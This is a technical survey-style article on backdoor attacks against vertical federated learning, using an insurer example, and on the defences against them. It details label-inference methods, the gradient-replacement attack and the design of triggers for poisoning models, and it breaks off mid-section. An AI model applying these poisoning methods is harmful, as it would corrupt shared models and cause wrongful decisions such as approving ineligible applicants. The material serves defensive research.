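# Backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning and three families of defence: statistical filtering, trigger reverse engineering and confusional autoencoders

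## How vertical federated learning works and where a backdoor can enter

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations that hold different information about the same people train one machine-learning model without pooling their raw data. It grew out of federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016 so that millions of phones could help train a model while their data stayed on the phones. In that original form, which researchers now call horizontal federated learning, every participant holds the same sort of data about different people and receives a copy of the finished model. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes VFL as involving a small number of organisations, usually from different industries, and gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for business customers. In VFL, each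 organisation keeps its own piece of the model, and no piece can make a prediction alone.

*Privacy-Enhancing Collaborative Information Sharing through Federated Learning* (2024) describes an insurer that wants to model claim losses better by using a technology firm's extra data on the same policyholders. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer with two outside suppliers, a provider of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. Suppose the second insurer wants to sort applicants into low, medium and high risk. It has their application forms and, for past customers, a record of the risk class each turned out to belong to. The wearable provider has activity data, and the healthcare centre has medical records. The pieces of information that go into the model are its features, and the risk classes are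 the labels. The insurer, which holds the labels and runs the training, is the active party. The two suppliers are passive parties, which contribute features but do not see the labels.

### One training step

The parties first agree on what each supplier gets in return, what kind of model each will run, and that everyone will take part in both training and later predictions. They then match up the three rows of data about each policyholder using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds the customer identifiers they have in common without revealing the rest of anyone's list.

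Training proceeds in small batches. The insurer picks a batch of customer identifiers and sends it to the suppliers. Suppose one customer in the batch is on the insurer's file as high risk. The wearable provider feeds this customer's activity data into its own neural network, the bottom model, which turns the data into a short list of numbers called the local embedding. The provider sends only this embedding to the insurer. The healthcare centre does the same with the customer's medical records, and the insurer computes its own embedding from the application form. The insurer then joins the three embeddings end to end and feeds them into another network, the top model, which gives a probability for each risk class. In some versions of vertical federated learning, the active party has no features and contributes only labels.

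Now the insurer compares the prediction with the label. If the top model gave "high risk" a probability of only 0.5, the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was, is fairly large. The insurer works out how the loss would change with small changes to the top model's parameters, and adjusts them to make it smaller. It also works out how the loss would change with small changes to each embedding. This second set of numbers, the gradient with respect to the embedding, goes back to the party that sent the embedding. For the wearable provider, with embedding h₁ and bottom-model parameters θ₁, the rest is the chain rule of calculus:

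∂L/∂θ₁ = (∂L/∂h₁) · (∂h₁/∂θ₁)

The first factor on the right comes from the insurer. The provider computes the second locally, multiplies the two, and updates its bottom model. The parties repeat this batch by batch until the loss stops falling. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) sets out the same loop as an algorithm. The loop matters for security because the insurer cannot check whether h₁ came from the provider's bottom model or whether the provider used the returned gradient as intended.

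Some systems add encryption. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the parties exchange embeddings and gradients under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers while they remain encrypted. A passive party then sees only gradients averaged over a whole batch. This protects the labels somewhat, but the encryption also prevents an insurer that receives the embeddings from inspecting them for anything odd.

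### One prediction

When a new applicant arrives, the insurer sends the applicant's identifier to both suppliers, and each returns an embedding. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the data held by the wearable provider, the healthcare centre and the insurer, B₁, B₂ and B₃ for their bottom models, and T for the top model. The prediction ŷ is

ŷ = T(B₁(x₁) ⊕ B₂(x₂) ⊕ B₃(x₃))

where ⊕ means that the lists of numbers stand one after another. The formula has a slot for each party, and the top model has learned to expect something in all three. A passive party therefore has two occasions to interfere, once while the model is learning and again whenever somebody uses it. In horizontal federated learning a participant who has planted a backdoor must still find some way to get the trigger into an input later on. Here the insurer asks for the attacker's numbers every time.

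### Two designs: SplitVFL and AggVFL

The formula above describes the design that Liu, Kang and colleagues named SplitVFL, in which the active party has a top model that learns. In the other design, AggVFL, the active party only combines the parties' outputs by a fixed rule. Each bottom model then produces one number per class, and the active party adds them up:

ŷ = softmax(B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + B₃(x₃))

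Softmax is a standard function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The combination step has no trainable parameters.

The gradients also differ. Suppose the summed outputs give probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for low, medium and high risk, and the true label is "high". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the insurer returns the gradient (0.2, 0.3, −0.5), which is the predicted probabilities with one subtracted at the true class. Only the true class has a negative entry, so anyone who sees this gradient for a single customer can infer the label, as Liu, Zou and colleagues proved. In SplitVFL, the gradient first passes back through the top model, which mixes the entries and makes the label harder for an attacker to infer.

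The design also determines which model can contain the backdoor. In SplitVFL, an attacker can train the top model to respond to a particular pattern in the embedding. AggVFL has no top model to corrupt, so the attacker trains its own bottom model to give the outputs of the desired class whenever a chosen pattern appears in its data. Most published attacks and defences concern SplitVFL.

### What a backdoor is

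A backdoor attack trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to give an answer the attacker chose on inputs that contain a hidden signal, called the trigger. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2018 attack on image classifiers. In its example, an attacker targets a model that reads traffic signs by pasting a small yellow square onto some of the training pictures and relabelling them "speed limit". The trained model then reads any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

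In the insurance example, the attacker is the wearable provider, and the target class, the answer it wants, is "low risk". It usually sends honest embeddings, and the insurer's predictions are unaffected. For a favoured applicant, it sends an embedding with the trigger instead, and T returns "low risk" whatever the application form and medical records contain. Zhao and colleagues describe this outcome as approving an otherwise ineligible application.

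The attack success rate (ASR) is one of two measures of how well such an attack works. It is the share of triggered samples from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Including samples that already belong to the target class can inflate the figure. Suppose that the insurer tests 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 really are low risk, and that the trigger turns 540 of the other 600 into "low risk". The ASR is 540 out of 600, or 90%. If the model also called the 400 low risk, counting all 1,000 would give 94%, even though the attack did not change the result for those 400. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts only validation samples from other classes. An ASR also needs a baseline, because even a model without a backdoor will sometimes mistake a high-risk applicant for a low-risk one.

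The second figure is clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test samples that the model classifies correctly. Many papers call it main task accuracy. An attack that ruins clean accuracy fails, because the insurer would stop using the model. In one experiment, Naseri and colleagues split small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, between two parties. Their attack reached an ASR of 85%, while clean accuracy fell by 4%.

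A third metric, utility recovery, is useful for judging defences. It is the share of triggered samples that a defended model classifies correctly. If a defence changes a triggered high-risk applicant's result from "low" to "medium", the attack has failed and the ASR falls, but the insurer still has the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues complain that earlier work neglected utility recovery.

### Who can see and change what

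In the usual threat model (the assumptions about what each side knows and can do), one passive party is the attacker and the active party is the defender. Chen and colleagues trust the active party because it already controls the labels and the top model, so it could change any prediction without a backdoor.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, describe what the attacker knows and can do. The wearable provider has its own data, correctly matched, and knows which customers are in each batch, though it cannot choose them. It can send any embedding of the length the insurer has fixed, and it can choose which rounds and which customers to use for its attack. It receives the gradients for its own embeddings and can use, scale or ignore them when it updates its bottom model. It does not see the labels, the top model or anything the healthcare centre sends. The insurer may or may not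 tell it the final predictions.

Attack papers generally assume that the attacker has a little outside knowledge. Bai and colleagues assume the attacker knows that one particular customer belongs to the target class. Naseri and colleagues give the attacker a set of extra labelled examples that resemble the training data. They also consider several colluding passive parties that each carry part of the trigger. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a real supplier would have even this much knowledge, since the insurer need not disclose what the classes mean.

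The defender's view is nearly the reverse. The insurer sees every label, every embedding it receives and every parameter of the top model. It can store embeddings, alter them before they reach the top model, and alter gradients before sending them out. It can also compare the suppliers with each other, which no supplier can do. But it has no access to the activity data or to the wearable provider's bottom model, and people cannot interpret an embedding by reading it. If the provider's embedding for one customer looks unusual, the insurer cannot check the customer's step count to see whether the customer is unusual too.

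This rules out many defences that work against backdoors elsewhere. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *FILTER* that the active party cannot prune suspicious neurons from networks it does not have, and may not even know how the features are divided among the parties. Some defences for ordinary training look for poisoned samples in the first rounds, when a model learns a backdoor faster than the real task. A passive party can evade these by behaving honestly in those rounds and attacking later.

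### Why the attacker has to work with the labels as they are

In the traffic-sign example, the attacker relabelled the pictures. This is called a dirty-label attack, and it is the easier kind because the attacker can put the trigger on any sample and attach the target label to it. The wearable provider cannot change the labels. If it adds a trigger to the embedding of a customer whom the insurer has on file as high risk, the top model trains on the trigger paired with the label "high risk". If the provider added the trigger to the embeddings of customers picked at random, the trigger would appear with every label, and the top model would learn nothing from it that the attacker could use.

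The provider can still mount a clean-label attack by putting the trigger only on customers who already belong to the target class. Because the trigger then repeatedly appears with the label "low risk" during training, the top model learns to rely on it. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He et al., 2023) describes such an attack, which replaced the embeddings of a very small number of target-class samples with a constructed vector and succeeded in up to 94% of cases. Bai and colleagues reported an average attack success rate above 90% on six datasets after poisoning 1% of the training samples. The attacker must know which customers are in the target class, so most attacks start with label inference, which means working out labels from gradients or embeddings.

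Hu and colleagues write that existing VFL backdoors are clean-label attacks because the server holds the labels, but Chen and colleagues count one of them, the gradient-replacement attack of Liu, Zou and colleagues, as dirty-label. In this attack, the attacker may know only one customer of the target class. It swaps embeddings between that customer and a customer with the trigger, then trains its bottom model on the triggered data with the gradient returned for the target-class customer. The bottom model learns as if the triggered customer had been labelled "low risk". The labels in the insurer's file never change, so the attack is literally clean-label, but it affects the attacker's own network as a false label would. The distinction matters because a defence that stops gradient replacement may not stop an attacker who marks genuine target-class samples.

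### Why the insurer cannot simply drop a suspect

In horizontal federated learning, a server that distrusts one participant can leave that participant's update out of the average and carry on. The insurer cannot drop the wearable provider in the same way, because this would leave the first slot in the prediction formula empty, and the top model has never learned to work without it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the parties would typically have to rebuild the system from scratch. The insurer would also lose the activity data, which were the reason for the partnership. And a statistical alarm is weak grounds for breaking a contract, since the supplier may be innocent.

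For the same reason, detection alone is less useful here than it sounds. An insurer that learns one applicant's embedding is probably poisoned still has to decide on the application. It would much rather have a model that gives the right answer despite the poisoning, or one that never learned the backdoor.

### Where the three families of defence act

The active party can intervene only in the parts of the process it controls: the embeddings it receives, the top model, and the labels and the gradients computed from them. Each of the three families of defence acts on one of these parts.

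| Stage | What the insurer has in hand | Defence that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings arrive during training | Numbers from each party, with labels | Statistical filtering |
| Insurer prepares the labels, before it computes loss and gradients | True labels | Confusional autoencoder: encoder |
| Training has ended | Finished top model | Trigger reverse engineering |
| Embeddings arrive for a new applicant | Numbers from each party, no label | Statistical filtering |
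| Top model gives its output | Predicted probabilities | Confusional autoencoder: decoder |

Statistical filtering flags or discards embeddings whose measured properties differ from those of honest ones. Trigger reverse engineering takes the trained model and searches, class by class, for the smallest input change that forces a prediction of that class. If "low risk" needs a far smaller change than the other classes, the model probably has a backdoor to it. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, comes from ordinary centralised learning, where the defender can search over changes to the picture. Naseri and colleagues note that an active party can search only over embeddings, and found the method less sensitive in that setting. AggVFL uses a fixed sum, so it has no trained top model to search.

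Both ideas entered the VFL literature as tests that He and colleagues built to find out whether their own attack would survive them. According to Li and colleagues, one test discards local embeddings whose length or individual values are unusual, and the other reconstructs a trigger for every class and looks for an outlier among them. The attack survived both tests, but this result does not show how well they work against cruder attacks.

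Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed the confusional autoencoder (CAE), which they abbreviated as CoAE, to stop passive parties from inferring labels from gradients. Before training the joint model, the insurer trains a pair of small networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each true label into a misleading soft label, which spreads probability over other classes. The joint model learns to predict these soft labels, so the gradients sent to the suppliers reflect them instead of the real labels. At prediction time, the decoder recovers the real class. The method is meant to deprive the attacker of the label information needed to plant a trigger, rather than to look for the trigger itself. Liu, Zou and colleagues state that they did not design it for an attacker who already has such information.

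Other authors classify the defences differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish label protection, where the CAE would belong, from purification, which covers both removing bad samples and repairing the model. Zhao and colleagues group defences by purpose: mitigating attacks during training, recovering the right answer, and detection.

Surveying these defences as of early 2025, Li and colleagues found little research, most of it in papers written mainly to present an attack, and judged the existing defences "neither universal nor effective". They attribute this to how the work is divided. Defences that alter embeddings or gradients tend to reduce accuracy because the model depends on those values. Defences that examine the model were designed for a defender who has all of it, and are less effective when the defender has only the top part. The CAE avoids both problems, but Li and colleagues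 list it as effective only against the gradient-replacement attack, and include the attack of He and colleagues among those that withstand it.

Several groups have published defences specifically for VFL since the survey, so its judgement does not account for them. These groups include Hu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Yuan, Li and colleagues. *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method detects triggered samples with high accuracy on both tabular and image data.

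## How the attacker finds samples of the target class

To plant a clean-label backdoor, the wearable provider must first find customers whom the insurer has labelled low risk. Choosing customers at random would mostly pair the trigger with other labels. If a fifth of the 50,000 training customers are low risk and the provider adds the trigger to 500 customers' records at random, about 100 of those customers will be labelled low risk and about 400 will have another label.

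The provider does not need to find every low-risk customer, though. A few hundred customers are enough if most of them belong to this target class. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) reports successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, even though label inference was not very accurate. The attack requires true target samples to clearly outnumber all the other samples that the attacker poisons.

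The provider can find such customers using the gradients the insurer returns, the embeddings its own bottom model produces, and anything it knows about individual customers.

### What a returned gradient reveals

In AggVFL, the returned gradient is negative only at the true class. To see why, write z for the summed outputs, which are called logits, and p for the probabilities that softmax makes of them. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y:

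pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Now differentiate L with respect to one logit zⱼ. The term −z_y contributes −1 if j is the true class and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is pⱼ again. So

∂L/∂z = p − t

where t is the label vector, with a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere. Because z is a plain sum, the gradient with respect to the provider's own output is the same vector.

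Suppose the logits for low, medium and high risk are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the customer's true class is "medium", the provider receives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.67, −0.76, 0.09). The only negative entry is at "medium", so the provider learns the right label even though the model's best guess was "low". Liu, Kang and colleagues report that this method, direct label inference, is up to 100% accurate when the active party's combining step is not trainable. It works only on customers in the training data, since no gradients come back at prediction time. But as *KDk* (2024) points out, the attacker can use the labels it finds as examples for another inference method.

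In SplitVFL, the top model mixes these entries. If it is a single linear layer, and W₁ holds the weights that it applies to the provider's embedding h₁, the provider receives

∂L/∂h₁ = W₁ᵀ(p − t)

The provider does not know W₁, so it can no longer look for the negative entry. But the gradient still depends on the label, so two customers with the same label and similar predictions produce similar gradients, which is enough for some attacks.

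### Recovering labels from a batch average

Encrypting the exchange does not stop this leak, because a provider still sees the batch-averaged gradients. Liu, Zou and colleagues proved that these gradients can determine every label.

Their argument concerns the last layer of the provider's bottom model. Suppose there are C classes and B customers in the batch, and that the last layer takes M numbers as input. The averaged gradient is a C × M matrix Q, which satisfies

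Q = UA

Here A is a B × M matrix that the provider can compute from its own data, and U is the C × B matrix of individual gradients p − t that the provider wants to recover. This gives M equations in B unknowns for each class. If the rows of A are independent, which requires B to be no larger than M, there is exactly one solution. The provider can then read each customer's label from the position of the negative entry in that customer's column of U. If the last layer takes 32 inputs, a batch of 32 or fewer customers does not protect their labels.

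Larger batches leave more unknowns than equations, but the attacker needs to know only which entry in each column is negative, not the exact values. It also knows that each column sums to zero. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore used gradient inversion, which requires no labelled samples. The attacker starts with random guesses at each customer's label and at what the other party sent. It computes the gradient those guesses would produce, measures the squared difference from the gradient it received, and adjusts the guesses to reduce it. When the two gradients match closely, it reads off the guessed labels.

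It requires the attacker to know how the insurer combines the outputs, which is easy with a fixed sum and softmax but hard with a private top model. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the published methods and lists one form of gradient inversion for SplitVFL. This form handles only two classes, and the attacker must know in advance how common each one is.

### Swapping embeddings and watching the gradient

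Bai and colleagues designed the label inference in VILLAIN for SplitVFL. The attacker starts with one customer whom it knows to be low risk. To test another customer, it first sends that customer's true embedding and records the length of the returned gradient, ‖g‖. The next time the customer appears in a batch, it sends the known low-risk customer's embedding instead and records the new length, ‖ĝ‖. It judges the customer to be low risk if

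‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ θ  and  ‖g‖ ≤ μ

where θ and μ are thresholds. If the customer really is low risk, the substituted embedding fits the label, the loss stays small and so does the gradient. If the customer is high risk, the substituted embedding pushes the prediction away from the label, and the gradient grows. The second condition rules out customers whose gradient was already large, since a high starting value could hide the increase.

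Testing everyone this way would disturb training, so the attacker also trains a small classifier on its embeddings to pick likely candidates. On CIFAR-10, it tested 14 samples from each batch of 128. Sending the same embedding repeatedly might alert the insurer, so once the attacker has found some target-class customers, it picks each substitute at random from their embeddings.

The attack in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one known sample but compares the direction of the gradients. In each batch, the attacker replaces its bottom model's input for five other samples with the known sample's data. If the gradient returned for one of the five has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the known sample's gradient, the attacker treats that sample as belonging to the target class.

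Bai and colleagues argue that only the size of the gradient carries label information, yet Xuan and colleagues' method uses its direction. The expression W₁ᵀ(p − t) suggests why both can succeed. Early in training, the prediction p is uncertain for every customer, so most gradients are large and their direction depends mainly on the label t. Later, p is close to t for most customers, and a large gradient appears mainly when a substituted embedding contradicts the label. Bai and colleagues indeed wait several passes through the data before swapping embeddings, while Xuan and colleagues begin as soon as the known sample's first gradient arrives.

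The directional method made some understandable mistakes, such as taking a few dogs for cats, but these had little effect on the backdoor. It became less reliable on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image collection, when Xuan and colleagues added layers to the top model. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise with a variance of 0.001 to the returned gradients cut the ASR to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, noise with a tenth of that variance stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20%. An insurer would therefore have trouble choosing the right amount of noise in advance.

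### Inferring labels from embeddings

Instead of using the returned gradients, an attacker can use what its own bottom model has learned. During training, the model may start to give similar embeddings to customers of the same class. Naseri and colleagues exploit this with a small set of labelled examples from outside the training data, with 40 images for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The attacker runs these examples through its bottom model, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and uses the classifier to label the training samples.

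The approach comes from an earlier attack by Fu and colleagues, called passive model completion because the attacker supplies its own substitute for the missing top model. *LADSG* (2025) describes an active version, in which the attacker enlarges its own gradients, for example with a higher learning rate, so that the top model depends more on the attacker's embeddings and those embeddings carry more information about the labels.

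The longer the attacker waits for good embeddings, the fewer rounds remain for poisoning. Naseri and colleagues trained for 100 rounds and varied the round at which the attacker stopped inferring labels and began poisoning. On CIFAR-10, switching at round 10 gave an ASR of only 35% because the inferred labels were poor, while switching at round 60 gave 85%. Switching at round 90 gave 37% because too few rounds remained for the model to learn the backdoor. They concluded that the attacker needs a label inference accuracy of about 60%, though this threshold applies only to the classes used in the attack. When the attacker had labelled examples for only four of the ten classes, its overall accuracy was 34% but the ASR was still 84%, because it only had to recognise two classes.

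An attacker with no labelled examples can sort its data into clusters, but must then work out which class each cluster represents. Jiang and colleagues try every possible assignment of labels to clusters, which means six assignments for three risk classes. The attacker trains a simulated model for one round under each assignment and keeps the one whose gradients are most similar to those it received in the real training. Ten classes would require more than 3.6 million simulated models, so a second version breaks the problem into two-class comparisons, and the number of trials then grows only with the cube of the number of classes. Both versions need data that cluster well. In SplitVFL, the comparison also relies on the real and simulated top models starting with weights of the same sign. The attacker cannot arrange this because the insurer sets up the real top model.

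Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, doubt that embeddings reveal labels as well as these attacks assume. They argue that bottom models mostly learn to describe the data, and that it is mostly the top model that connects the description to a label. In their tests, clustering recovered 86% of labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 19% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. Model completion reached 94% on MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10. Moving three layers from the bottom models to the top model cut the accuracy of clustering on CIFAR-10 from 38% to 19% and barely changed the joint model's accuracy. The insurer could therefore reduce this leak by putting more of the layers in the top model when it designs the system.

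They also tested whether the attacks depend on labels that match visible groups in the data. When they replaced the ten digit labels with "odd" and "even", the reported accuracy of model completion on MNIST fell from 94% to 19%. This drop is misleading because they scaled down the odd-even results to account for easier guessing. A perfect attack on that task would score 20%, so 19% means the attack still got about 93% of the labels right. The low scores on the original CIFAR-10 task are stronger evidence for their argument.

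One advantage of embedding-based methods for the attacker is that noise in the returned gradients affects them less. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* reports that gradient noise greatly weakened two rival attacks but not its own, which uses an inference model trained on the attackers' data. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that separates classes by the distribution of their embeddings and still works against two defences designed to protect labels.

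### How much the attacker must already know

The methods differ in how many labels they need at the start. Most groups tested on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | Tested by | Labelled samples needed | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | Liu, Zou and colleagues | None | 97.7% of labels correct with batches of 128; 89.3% with batches of 2,048 |
| Embedding swapping | Bai and colleagues | One from the target class | 96% of selected samples correct with two parties; 65% with 16 parties |
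| Classifier on embeddings | Liu, Zou and colleagues | 40, or four per class | 70% of labels correct |

The figure for embedding swapping covers only the samples that the attacker judged to be target-class, so it doesn't measure how many target-class samples the attacker missed. It is not the same as accuracy over all samples, but it is the right measure for a backdoor. Bai and colleagues found that passive model completion scored 68% on it in their own setting. Gradient inversion has the best figures and needs no labels, but it attacks the weaker AggVFL design.

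The attack success rate fell from 99% with two parties to 24% with 16, where each party holds only a sixteenth of the picture and has less influence on the prediction.

Some attacks, such as the one by He and colleagues, skip inference and assume that the attacker already knows several target-class samples. A wearable provider might well know a few labels, for instance if some of its own employees are insured and know their risk class. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a real supplier would know even this much, and conclude that no existing attack is feasible without such knowledge. They suggest that a realistic attacker would cluster its samples, give each cluster its own trigger, and find out what each trigger does by using it after the model is in service.

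### The gradient-replacement attack

An attacker can avoid working out labels by making the insurer compute the gradient the attacker wants. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) introduced this gradient-replacement attack, and Liu, Zou and colleagues later extended it to encrypted systems.

Suppose the wearable provider knows that Anna is low risk. It has also chosen a pattern in its activity data as the trigger, and Ben's data contain the pattern. Ben is on file as high risk, though the provider does not know this. In the later version, one training step runs as follows:

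1. The provider runs Ben's data through its bottom model and sends the resulting embedding in Anna's place.
2. The insurer combines it with the other parties' embeddings for Anna, compares the prediction with Anna's label, and returns a gradient. In AggVFL, if the prediction was (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which tells the bottom model to raise its output for "low risk".
3. The provider applies this gradient to Ben's data, after multiplying it by an amplification factor γ. Its bottom model learns to give a low-risk output for data that contain the trigger.
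4. The provider discards the gradient that came back for Ben himself, which would have taught the model "high risk".

In the original version, the provider sends Anna's own embedding, records the gradient it receives, and reuses that gradient for Ben. Neither version requires the provider to read a label from a gradient. Encryption does not prevent the attack, because the provider can move an encrypted number from one customer to another without knowing its value.

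If the provider knew Ben's label, it could forge the gradient directly. In AggVFL it would add one at "high" and subtract one at "low", which turns (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) into (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4). This arithmetic also works under homomorphic encryption. With swapping, the attacker doesn't need to infer the label.

A trainable top model may learn to undo the backdoor if the provider also sends Ben's triggered embedding under his own name, because the model is then trained on that embedding with the label "high risk". The provider therefore sends a random vector for Ben during training. It sends the real output of its bottom model only at prediction time, when it wants the trigger to work.

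One known target-class sample is enough, but Liu, Zou and colleagues used ten in their experiments. With γ set to 10, the backdoor worked and clean accuracy stayed high, but larger values damaged the main task. Liu, Yi and Chen found that making the top model trainable stopped the attack on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags.

Xuan and colleagues retested gradient replacement as a comparison for their own method and found it much less reliable. Its ASR was 99% on images of breast tissue, but 52% on film reviews, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet. On ImageNet it also reduced clean accuracy from 80% to 73%. The result depended strongly on which target sample the attacker knew.

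The confusional autoencoder is also meant to block this attack. The insurer uses it to disguise Anna's label, so the gradient returned for Anna no longer clearly pushes towards "low risk".

### How often label inference fails

Zhao and colleagues tested nine attacks in BVBench, a common test platform that includes datasets whose features naturally come from separate sources. They found that the signals used for label inference are unstable over time. Gradients separate the classes only early in training, before the model fits most of the labels. Embeddings become informative only when the bottom model has learned something. How quickly this happens depends on the task, and the attacker can't control it.

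The evidence on gradients is somewhat inconsistent. Liu, Xu and colleagues also expect the differences between classes to fade as training settles. But when they sorted gradients into classes, accuracy was very low both early and late in training, and sometimes below random guessing, even on MNIST. Bai and colleagues reported 94% on the same dataset. The difference may be partly because Bai and colleagues' attacker swaps embeddings as well as observing, which forces a response that depends on the label.

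To measure how much label errors matter, Zhao and colleagues manually set the label quality in LFBA, an attack that infers labels from gradients. On Vehicle, a table of sensor readings split between two parties, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the ASR by more than 25%. Label errors weaken the attack because each wrongly chosen sample uses up part of the poisoning budget and trains the top model to associate the trigger with another class.

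LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle. It failed on PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, and on Satellite, which divides satellite images among 16 parties. The attack failed on Satellite even when Zhao and colleagues gave it the true labels, so poor label inference cannot be the only reason for the failure. The attacker must also get the top model to rely on the trigger more than on the honest parties' data that arrive with it.

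## How the trigger is tied to the target class

Once the wearable provider has a list of customers who are probably low risk, it must make the top model respond to a trigger. Most attacks use the clean-label method. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker then adds the trigger to samples from the target class during training and to samples from other classes at prediction time.

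Attackers can insert the trigger into the embedding, or into their own data before the bottom model processes it. Two newer attacks depart from this pattern, one by having several parties share a trigger and the other by having no trigger to learn.

### How the top model learns the shortcut

A top model with a single linear layer shows why the method works. Such a model gives each risk class a score by multiplying every number in the embeddings by a weight and adding up the results. Write w for the weights it applies to the provider's embedding h when it scores "low risk", and p for the probability it currently gives to that class. After a training step on a customer whose label is "low risk", the weights change by

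Δw = η(1 − p)h

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. If the customer has a different label, the change is −ηph.

Now suppose the provider adds the same trigger E to the embeddings of many low-risk customers. Each of these steps adds η(1 − p)E to the weights. The honest parts of the embeddings differ from customer to customer, but E is always the same, so its contributions build up. Write c for the sum of all the factors η(1 − p), and w₀ for the weights without these contributions. When the provider later adds E to a high-risk applicant's embedding, the low-risk score changes by

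w · E = w₀ · E + c‖E‖²

where ‖E‖ is the length of the trigger. The second term is the backdoor. It grows with the number of poisoned samples and with the square of the trigger's length. Real top models usually have several layers, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

It does show the cost of a wrong label: every triggered customer from another class subtracts ηpE from the weights.

The factor (1 − p) makes clean-label attacks harder. If the model already gives a customer a 95% chance of being low risk, the factor is 0.05. If it gives 30%, the factor is 0.7, or 14 times as large. A clean-label attacker can use only customers who really are low risk, and their honest data already lead the model to the right answer. The factor is therefore small, and the model learns little from the trigger. An attacker can get round this by removing its own honest data from the poisoned samples or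 by making the trigger stronger.

### Replacing the whole embedding

In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, He and colleagues replace the whole embedding of the honest data with a constructed vector, the replacement trigger, both on the few poisoned training samples and at prediction time.

In the insurance example, the top model would repeatedly receive exactly the same numbers from the wearable provider, each time with a different application form but always with the label "low risk". He et al. designed the attack for two parties, where the active party also has its own features, so the vector has to produce the target class whatever the values of those features.

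Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, explain that the attacker constructs the vector by finding the densest point in a group of similar embeddings. The attacker uses mean-shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves a point to the average of its neighbours until it stops moving. For low-risk customers, the densest point is a typical low-risk embedding. The attacker then multiplies the vector by a scaling factor to increase its influence on the top model. The trigger is therefore an exaggerated version of an embedding that the model would probably classify as low risk anyway, and the poisoned training strengthens that response.

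To avoid attention, the attacker limits the size of the trigger vector. According to Zhao and colleagues, the limits are the largest value at each position among clean embeddings and the largest overall length of any clean embedding. These limits hide the trigger less well than it may seem, because a single outlier can raise them. If most clean embeddings have a length near 1.5 but one unusual customer's has a length of 3, the trigger can also have a length of 3. Zhao and colleagues found that such a trigger was still highly abnormal, and that a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean embeddings easily detected it.

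Later papers use different names for the attack. Liu, Lou and colleagues call it BASL. Zhao and colleagues test BackSplitVFL, which appears from its name and description to be the same attack.

### Adding a pattern to the embedding

Bai and colleagues argue that an active party can easily detect a fixed pattern that replaces part of an embedding. In VILLAIN, the attacker adds the trigger to the true embedding instead. Two poisoned customers then still have different embeddings, because the honest part differs. The additive trigger is

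E = M ⊗ (βΔ)

Here M is a mask with a one at each position the trigger uses and a zero elsewhere, Δ is the pattern, β sets its strength, and ⊗ means multiplying position by position.

The mask selects the embedding positions whose values have the highest standard deviation across customers. A change there is harder to notice because the values already vary a lot. Bai and colleagues also consider these positions the most important in the embedding, so changing them should affect the prediction more.

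The trigger raises the values at two selected positions, lowers them at the next two, and so on. Bai and colleagues adapted this pattern from an earlier attack that lays faint stripes over pictures. Each value changes by β times the average standard deviation of the selected positions. β is 0.4 by default, which keeps the change to less than half of the average variation.

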